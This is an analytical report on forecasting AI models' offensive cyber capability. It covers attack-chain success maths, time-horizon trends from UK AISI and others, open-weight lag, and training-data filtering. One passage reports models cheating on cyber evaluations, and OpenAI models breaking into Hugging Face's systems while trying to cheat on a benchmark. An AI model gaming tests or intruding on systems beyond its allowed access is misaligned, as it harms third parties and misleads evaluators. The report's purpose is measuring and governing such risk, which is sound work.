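If a jump is real, a forecaster would at least like to know when it is coming. Snell and colleagues, who predict this from fine-tuned models, describe the start of success with a line that is flat and then rises:

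score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, E the loss at which success begins, B the score before that point, and A the steepness of the rise. More fine-tuning examples move E towards weaker models, following the formula

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants. Snell and colleagues fitted both formulas to fine-tuned models, then set D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when success would begin without fine-tuning.

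The method worked with models trained on about 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On CommonsenseQA and a grammar test, it worked only across about a twofold gap in compute. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval across a thousandfold gap, but only for problems that small models could already solve.

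Snell and colleagues' trial on the APPS programming benchmark comes closest to a real forecast. Meta's three Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion, but had no larger model trained on the same data to test this. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and hacking requires combining skills in this way.

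### A 32-step attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", in which a model must attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. If each step succeeds with the same probability p and the first failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 steps is p^32, the same formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used for digits.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average steps completed before failing or finishing |
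|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

Going from 90% to 98% reliability looks like a modest gain on any test of single steps, but it makes a completed attack about 15 times more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, express the same relation as a length of task. A model completes a task of H steps with probability s when

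H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that completes each step of an attack with 90% reliability has about an even chance of finishing a 7-step attack. At 95% reliability, it has about the same chance of finishing 14 steps, and at 98%, 34 steps. When reliability is already high, small gains greatly lengthen the attacks a model can complete.

How sudden this looks depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves the failure rate per step, starting from 20%. Models spaced ten times apart in compute would then complete the attack 0.1%, 3%, 19% and 44% of the time. If a developer followed the second model with one whose training recipe had the same effect as 50 times more compute, the success rate would rise from 3% to about 37% in one release.

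### What changes when steps depend on each other

Real agents can notice a failure and try again. If a model succeeds at a step half the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts raise its reliability to 87.5% and five raise it to 97%. Over 32 steps, the chance of completing the attack is practically zero with one attempt per step, 1.4% with three, 36% with five and 88% with eight. Retrying more often, or having a larger token budget, can therefore make the success rate jump even if the model's skill at each attempt has not changed. An attacker can also restart the whole operation. Twenty independent attempts with a 3% chance each give about an even chance of at least one success, though early failures against a defended network might alert the defenders.

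Alternative routes help in a similar way. Two independent routes, each with a 19% chance of success, give a combined chance of 35%. There may also be fewer separate obstacles than steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the 32 steps of AISI's range as grouped into nine milestones. If each milestone were a single obstacle, 90% reliability on each would give a 39% chance of success instead of 3%.

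Retries do not help when the model lacks a necessary skill. Suppose it is 99% reliable at each of 31 steps but cannot do the last one. It will never complete the attack, but if the next model learns the missing skill equally well, the success rate rises from zero to 72%. This would be a real jump in one component, like those Du and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues observed, and an average over all 32 steps would give little warning of it.

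Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and supplied both the plan and the necessary facts. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of an error-free run fell below half within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, models made more errors, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, whereas R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100.

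Data on software tasks also depart from the simple formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should then be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was only a sixth to a quarter of that length, so success declines more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies. Ord has since concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

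*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparisons across different tasks cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. If tasks vary in difficulty, the average failure rate appears to fall even when it is constant within every task, because the long tasks that agents complete tend to be ones that suit them. Differences between target networks have the same effect. A model that is 99% reliable per step on half of all networks and 90% reliable on the rest would complete 38% of 32-step attacks, while a model with the same average reliability, 94.5%, on every network would complete only 16%. Repeated runs on the same task can distinguish a falling failure rate from differences in difficulty, so testers have a reason to record where every attempt on a cyber range stops.

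### Gradual steps, sudden attacks

Schaeffer and colleagues explain why a score can jump when the underlying skill grows smoothly. The jump can still be dangerous, because all-or-nothing measures are sometimes the ones that matter. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but grows continuously on a finer one. For a legal or company threshold, the answer depends on what the threshold covers. Meta's covers the automated compromise of a corporate-scale network, which a model either achieves or does not. Partial intrusions can also do damage, so a regulator might reasonably set a threshold for them too, and that threshold would be easier to forecast.

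Forecasters can extrapolate components that improve smoothly, but any error grows when they convert the result into the chance of completing an attack. If the forecast for reliability per step is 95%, give or take 2 points, the chance of completing 32 steps could be anywhere from 10% to 38%. Measuring reliability that precisely is hard even for an existing model, since 100 attempts at a step leave a standard error of about 2 points. Forecasters should also convert the whole range of possible reliabilities, not just the middle value. If 90%, 95% and 98% are equally likely, the middle value gives a 19% chance of a completed attack, but the average over all three is 25%, and there is a one-in-three chance that the model completes more than half of its attempts.

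Cyber test results fit this pattern. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the average number of steps completed on the 32-step range rose from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, while complete attacks rose from 0 to 3 in 10 attempts. If the steps were independent, those averages would imply completion rates of about 22% and 46%. The observed rates are somewhat lower, but ten attempts per model are too few to reject the simple formula.

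Other results suggest that chaining steps may be a separate skill. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual cyber tasks but fail when they must carry out several in sequence or fix their own errors. If so, tests of individual steps would overestimate a model that lacks this skill, and would not show the jump in capability when a later model acquires it.

Neither set of results can show whether a hacking ability has a true threshold, because the models differ in size, data and post-training all at once, and AISI tested only a handful of them. Testing this would need a series of models trained with the same recipe, several seeds at each size, and enough attempts at each step to detect rare successes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable jumps in capability are. *From Approximation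 to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says that some jumps are artefacts and others are real, and lists forecasting a threshold from small-scale experiments as an open problem.

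## How fast has cyber capability grown, and how is that measured?

Since late 2024, the length of hacking tasks that the best AI models can complete has doubled about every five months. Researchers measure this length by how long a task would take a human expert. Two models from April 2026 did much better than expected from this trend and solved nearly all of the tasks used to estimate the trend. The measured pace depends on how many tokens testers let a model use.

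### How to estimate a time horizon

METR developed the method for software engineering, and other researchers have applied it to hacking. They collect tasks of widely varying difficulty, then time experts on them or ask experts to estimate how long they would take. A model attempts all the tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the usual curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

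where P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time t, h is its 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

h₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model should complete half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks.

To measure progress, the researchers repeat this for successive models and fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best ones:

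h(T) = h₀ × 2^(T/d)

Here T is the number of months since the starting date, h₀ is the horizon on that date, and d is the doubling time. If the horizon grows from 10 minutes to 80 minutes in two years, it has doubled three times, so d is eight months.

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) gave an early estimate of how fast time horizons for hacking are growing, using tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The horizon doubled about every five months. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, meaning they were estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that would take an expert six minutes.

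The six-minute horizon was probably too low. For Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag challenges, Peters used the fastest human team's time, which is shorter than a typical expert would need. Peters agreed with a commenter that this could largely explain why the horizons were so far below METR's for software. Each model also had only one attempt per task, and many of the human times were AI-assisted estimates.

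### The UK AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published the most closely watched series of measurements. Its tasks test separate skills, such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in late 2025, estimated that the 50% horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute called its doubling time of roughly eight months an upper bound, so growth might have been faster.

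UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. This trend starts in late 2024, when reasoning models emerged, while the trend estimated three months earlier appears to include the slower growth before them. The 70% difference between the two rates therefore does not mean that progress sped up by that much in three months.

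Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. UK AISI said in May that it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Its test suite was also becoming too easy to answer that question. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once testers removed the token limit. If a model never fails, the tasks cannot show at what task length its success rate would start to fall. Even a perfect result on six tasks leaves much uncertain, because a model able to solve only 61% of similar tasks would have a one-in-twenty chance of solving all six.

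### How firm are the doubling times?

UK AISI had few models to fit a trend to, so it recalculated its 4.7-month estimate with each model left out in turn. The results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the estimate did not depend on one unusual model, at least before Mythos Preview. But this check cannot detect errors that affect every model, such as wrong estimates of how long tasks take humans.

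Experts were timed completing just over a third of the tasks. The other times are estimates, and even the six longest tasks have few timed attempts. If every time were wrong by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would still be right. Errors that grow with task length would distort the doubling time too. For example, if the estimates were right for ten-minute tasks but double the true times for ten-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between, a measured doubling time of 4.7 months would really be about 5.7 months.

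The token limit makes a larger difference. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare old and new models, and acknowledged that this understated what the newest models could do. Longer tasks usually take more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later repeated the estimate with 50 million tokens. The 80% horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Across models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A trend 60% steeper than a 4.7-month doubling would double every 2.9 months. The 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation, because it is longer than any task in the suite the institute described in May.

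Figures from Lyptus Research, a non-profit that Peters formed in Australia after the first study, show a similar effect. Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, had planned a larger study with repeated attempts, tasks based on real vulnerabilities and time estimates from professionals. Lyptus tested models on 291 tasks and worked with ten security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

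Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. It grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, the same gain on the original budget would take about ten months.

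The two studies by Peters and colleagues agree fairly well on how fast time horizons have grown recently, but not on how long they are. A horizon of six minutes in mid-2025, doubling every five months, would have reached about 16 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out. Lyptus's figure of three hours is 11 times that. Some of the difference may be real progress, but the new tasks and human times probably account for much of it. Forecasters should therefore not compare a forecast that starts from one study's horizon with another study's result.

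| Estimate | Success rate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | Previous five years | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, long trend | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
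| Lyptus, recent trend | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

METR's software engineering results give some independent support for the fast growth measured in cyber capability. UK AISI calculated from them that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Software engineering overlaps with hacking, but METR used different tasks and human completion times, so an error in the UK suite is unlikely to explain the fast growth in both. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) mentions UK AISI's suggestion that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

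Models can also cheat on tests, and undetected cheating can make a model seem better at the intended task than it is. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations (*Updates on AISI's work*). The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a cyber benchmark (Epoch AI, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

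### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI uses two cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion, which a time horizon built from separate tasks does not show. One is "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a corporate network described earlier, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the corporate network scenario rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Increasing the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. This improvement required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. A 59% gain would take Opus 4.6 from 9.8 steps to 15.6, close to the average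 of 16 that UK AISI later reported for it.

The steps vary in difficulty. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the researchers estimated that those steps would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. UK AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours. Progress on the industrial system was much slower, with the newest models averaging 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and never completing more than three.

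The UK's National Cyber Security Centre summarised these developments in March 2026 and, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the cost of a full attempt at about £65. Models did much worse where they had little relevant training data, for example in reverse engineering, and when they had to manage several processes at once.

No model in the study completed either attack, but soon afterwards, in April, Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, UK AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model, which completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. No model had completed the industrial attack before. Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but UK AISI concluded that a later version of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what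 the best models can do.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the corporate attack. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* gives the model's success rate as 2 in 10, from the institute's April evaluation, but the rate in the May figures is 3 in 10.

By July the best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four publicly released closed models had completed the attack, and the two most reliable did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

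These success rates roughly match the longer time horizon. If b is 1, an 80% horizon of 14 hours implies a 50% horizon of 56 hours and a 74% chance of completing a 20-hour task. The 2-hour horizon, measured with fewer tokens, implies only a 29% chance. One rough match is weak evidence, especially since the range allowed up to 100 million tokens. But a forecaster who relied on the 2-hour figure would have badly underestimated the risk of a complete intrusion.

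The simulated networks are easier targets than well-run real ones. UK AISI and CAISI point out that "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive tools, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was built with a route to the goal. The model also starts with access to the network. The National Cyber Security Centre found that models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect.

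*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on another set of ranges, some with defences. The models could sometimes alter malicious code to get past a machine's defences, but they left warning signs. They also missed hidden points of entry and struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in, and their performance varied greatly between runs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that tests of attack alone leave out the help AI gives defenders. So even if the growth in test scores is real, the chance of breaking into a well-defended company could be growing more slowly.

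### From Cybench to harder tests

Cybench, released in 2024, shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful for forecasting. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the best score without guidance rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models scored below 25% through late 2024, and the steep rise came in the second half of 2025.

These scores are not strictly comparable. Some companies tested only a subset of the challenges, including Anthropic, whose Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of its subset on the first attempt, according to Peters. Irregular notes that some older scores also include a downward correction for solutions in the training data. A score of 82% leaves little room for improvement. On the full set of 40, two successive gains of one logit each would raise such a score from 33 challenges to 37 and then 39.

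Scores on private tests also rose steeply in 2025, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the whole rise. On the hardest of Irregular's unpublished challenges, the average score of leading models stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Better reasoning, training data and tools all contributed, and Irregular did not test a single model family with a fixed set-up. On OpenAI's private capture-the-flag test, scores rose similarly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

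In UK AISI's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In a later comparison by the institute, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%.

RAND found that by mid-2026, people without cyber expertise could use AI agents to solve all of the harder challenges from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, both novices and technically skilled participants had found these challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025.

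As older tests become too easy, researchers need another way to compare models over time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The index ranks Mythos Preview clearly above GPT-5.5, but UK AISI's expert tasks had GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. The choice of test can therefore change which model appears more dangerous, even when both models are finished.

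Scores continued to rise in autumn 2026 on FrontierCyber, a harder set of 226 challenges that Irregular built around real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left most of the challenges unsolved, so the test should remain useful for a while. The assessment does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out later.

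GPT-6 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cyber capability, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI announced this before release, in *Path to Astra*, but based the assessment on tests of the trained model rather than on a trend.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot later withdraw it or reliably prevent misuse. Researchers therefore measure how long these models take to match the best closed ones. If an open model released in June performs as well as the best closed model from February, the lag is four months.

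UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well on standalone tasks as Opus 4.6, from February. On the cyber range it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. The institute did not try to find the best set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months.

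In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months on its cyber index, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In May, Epoch AI had estimated a four-month lag in general capability. Open models may be further behind in hacking than in other skills, though Epoch AI made the two estimates several months apart.

A single figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones can hide large differences between skills. The open-weight model Kimi K3, released in July, completed the 32-step corporate attack in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after a closed model first completed it. But it was much weaker on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. UK AISI and CAISI report that the best models managed to run code of their choice in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while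 Kimi K3 did so in none.

For a planned open-weight model, the lag between open and closed models may be more useful than an extrapolated trend. If open models usually match the closed frontier after six months, a forecaster can estimate the abilities of a model due in six months by testing today's best closed model. This avoids predicting a score that no model has yet reached. But it assumes that the new developer can keep up, and UK AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

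### What a trend can say about one planned model

Suppose a developer's models usually match the best available, its next model is due for release in nine months, and the best models now have an 80% horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens. The new model's horizon would be about 4.4 hours if horizons double every eight months, and about 9.2 hours if they double every 4.1 months. This range covers only the uncertainty about the doubling time. A single model can also depart widely from a trend, as the jumps of April 2026 show.

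A company whose models usually trail the best by six months should start with a forecast below the record trend. If the trend predicts a record horizon of 4 hours on the release date, a doubling time of 4.7 months implies a horizon of about 1.7 hours for this company's model. This estimate would be too low if the company had just found a much better training method or acquired far more compute.

The release date is uncertain before training. If the developer postponed release by three months, the same 4.7-month trend would predict a horizon 56% longer, even if the delay was for legal work and the model did not change. The planned date also does not show when the model will first become dangerous inside the company, which may be well before release.

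A trend by date combines the effects of larger training runs, better data, new training methods and better tools, so it cannot show what any one of them contributes. The forecast horizon is the same whether a developer plans to add many worked examples of hacking to the training data or remove them all. Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps on the corporate network, while the best American models averaged 28.5 in the month it came out. To predict such a difference before training, a forecaster would need to know how the developers' plans differed.

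## What do the planned data and architecture reveal?

A regulator who saw a developer's full training plan could forecast hacking ability somewhat better than one who saw only the compute figure. Better training data can improve a model as much as several times more compute, and a plan to train on security tasks is a reason to expect the model to be better at hacking. A plan to leave out hacking material is much weaker evidence that the model will be worse at it, because most of the skill seems to come from general training in programming.

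### Moonshot's comparison

The most direct evidence comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. During that extra training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the general data for mid-training (an intermediate stage like the one Reflection used for Beam).

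According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot did not want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability, so it removed security-related data from both training stages and kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, it compared the released model with a checkpoint trained with that data.

Moonshot used an internal test based on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores, including one for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

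| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed (released) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points with the security data and by 48 points, or 83% as much, without it. Points understate differences near the top of a test, but on the logit scale the released model's gain was still about 73% as large.

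If a regulator had read the plan and assumed that removing the security data would keep the model at Kimi K3's level, the forecast would have been 48 points too low. A regulator who overlooked the removal but correctly forecast the score of the version trained with that data would have been only 9.5 points too high. In this case, knowing how much general post-training Moonshot planned was far more important than knowing what it planned to leave out.

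The 9.5-point effect is uncertain. All four scores are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved. If the test was that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks without the data, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

Moonshot also left pretraining unchanged. Kimi K3.1 Pro started from the finished Kimi K3, so it kept whatever that model had already learned about security. A developer who removed security material from the pretraining data might reduce cyber capability more. Maier adds that the announcement includes no information on training data or compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much material Moonshot removed or how much its filter missed.

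### Hacking as a by-product of general skill

Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the abilities of Mythos Preview, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced as a general-purpose model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for cyber capabilities and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks.

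The weaker version is consistent with a good deal of incidental security training. Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking either, yet it found security tasks among its reinforcement learning tasks. Without a comparison like Moonshot's, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much such material contributed to Mythos Preview's cyber capability.

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability to develop exploits a step change over earlier frontier models. They were most concerned that it could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into complete attacks. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the relevant warning sign in the training plan would have been the planned improvement in coding and autonomous work, and a regulator who searched the plan for hacking material would have found little cause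 for alarm.

A forecast of coding ability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, however. CAISI tested seven models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, and on two hacking benchmarks. Coding scores correlated at 0.88 with scores on CVE-Bench, which uses known vulnerabilities, but at 0.74 with scores on Cybench. The best model at coding solved 66.7% of the software problems and 46.9% of Cybench, while another model solved 42.6% of the software problems and 49.5% of Cybench. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but exceptions like this would matter to a regulator judging a single model.

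Kimi K3 was such an exception, with hacking results well below what its general ability suggested. Its training data may be one reason. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says the results support an American accusation that Moonshot trained the model on outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests, so its outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits.

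Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the gap between open and closed models less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations, including the ability to recover from setbacks. Moonshot's later results fit this explanation better. If Kimi K3 had mainly lacked security knowledge, more training without security data should not have raised its exploit score from 33% to 81%.

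### Deliberately weaker and stronger hackers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. According to the release announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities.

The results are consistent with some success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports improvements in several other areas, including a rise from 57.1% to 80.6% on a test of reasoning about documents. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by thezvi, summarises the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests) as showing greater general capability than Opus 4.6 but similar cyber capability. If cyber capability normally rises with general capability, something seems to have limited it in Opus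 4.7.

But the comparison is between two successive models, which differ in many ways besides the attempted reduction. To show how much the attempt achieved, Anthropic would have to test a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it. The next model, Opus 4.8, was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations with its safeguards switched off, though it remained substantially behind Mythos Preview. A regulator could not safely have assumed that any reduction would carry over from one model to the next.

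Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a specialised model that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as the company's answer to big security models. A specialised model may be much better at hacking than its size and training compute suggest. A regulator should therefore raise its forecast of a model's offensive cyber capability when the plan includes a large programme of security training, but lower it only slightly when the plan excludes one.

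### Why filtering works better in biology and medicine

Filtering training data has worked much better in other fields. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), developers removed text on dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) before training language models. The models did poorly on proxy tests of knowledge about biological threats, while their general capabilities were unaffected. They still did poorly on those tests after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens meant to restore the missing knowledge.

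In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. Removing tokens reduced medical ability just as much, with less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, token filtering caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine. If that figure held for a frontier model, a filtered model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

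Moonshot's filter did not have a comparable effect on hacking, but the experiments differed in method as well as subject. Moonshot filtered data only in the later stages of training, while the other researchers filtered the pretraining text. Moonshot also tested an agent on long practical tasks.

The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming probably explains much of the difference. A model needs specific facts to answer questions about a pathogen or a drug, and most of these appear in recognisable documents. To exploit a software flaw, it has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program will do with unusual input, write a small program and fix it when it fails. Ordinary debugging teaches all these skills. An agent can also look up many of the facts it needs, and Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint.

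A stricter filter would soon start to remove useful programming material, because bug reports, security patches and advice on safe coding all explain how software goes wrong. Token-level filtering might help by deleting a passage about an exploit while keeping the code around it, but Rathi and Radford tested it only on medicine. Filtering should work best on the parts of hacking that have least in common with everyday programming. Reverse engineering may be one of these, since *Sovereign by necessity?* links models' weak results there to scarce training data.

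No published study appears to have pretrained otherwise identical models with and without security text and then compared how well they hack. A developer could run this experiment on small models before a large run, but the result might not carry over. In medicine, Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, so a small trial would underestimate the effect on a large model. Small models also fail most hard challenges with or without security text, so the developer would have to compare their loss on security text or their scores on easier subtasks.

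### What better data is worth

Data quality also affects general ability, and a forecast based on compute alone omits it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much data and model design had each improved. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a publicly known method for building and training a model and a public dataset of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of method and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

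At 10^19 FLOP, better data had the same effect as using 12 times more compute, and better models had the same effect as using 3.7 times more. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they were equivalent to using about 44 times more compute.

The table shows how these factors would affect a forecast if they also applied to large models. As in the earlier example, it assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds one logit to a score, and that a forecaster using 2019 data and methods predicts 30%.

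| Improvement since 2019 | Equivalent increase in compute | Score instead of 30% | Compute needed to match a 2019-style run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12 times | 56% | 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Models | 3.7 times | 43% | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Both | 44 times | 69% | 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP |

A forecaster who ignored the better data would be wrong by 26 points. The last column also shows how a fixed legal threshold becomes outdated as data and methods improve. With 2025 data and methods, a developer could match a 2019-style model trained at Europe's 10^25 FLOP threshold using about a fortieth of the compute.

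The factors may be quite different for a frontier model. Beam's pretraining took about 330,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the study. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a mixture of good and bad text. Strict filtering can do harm at that scale, because it leaves less text and forces the developer to repeat it many times. They also think their method undervalues improvements in model design, which mainly helped by making very large training runs possible.

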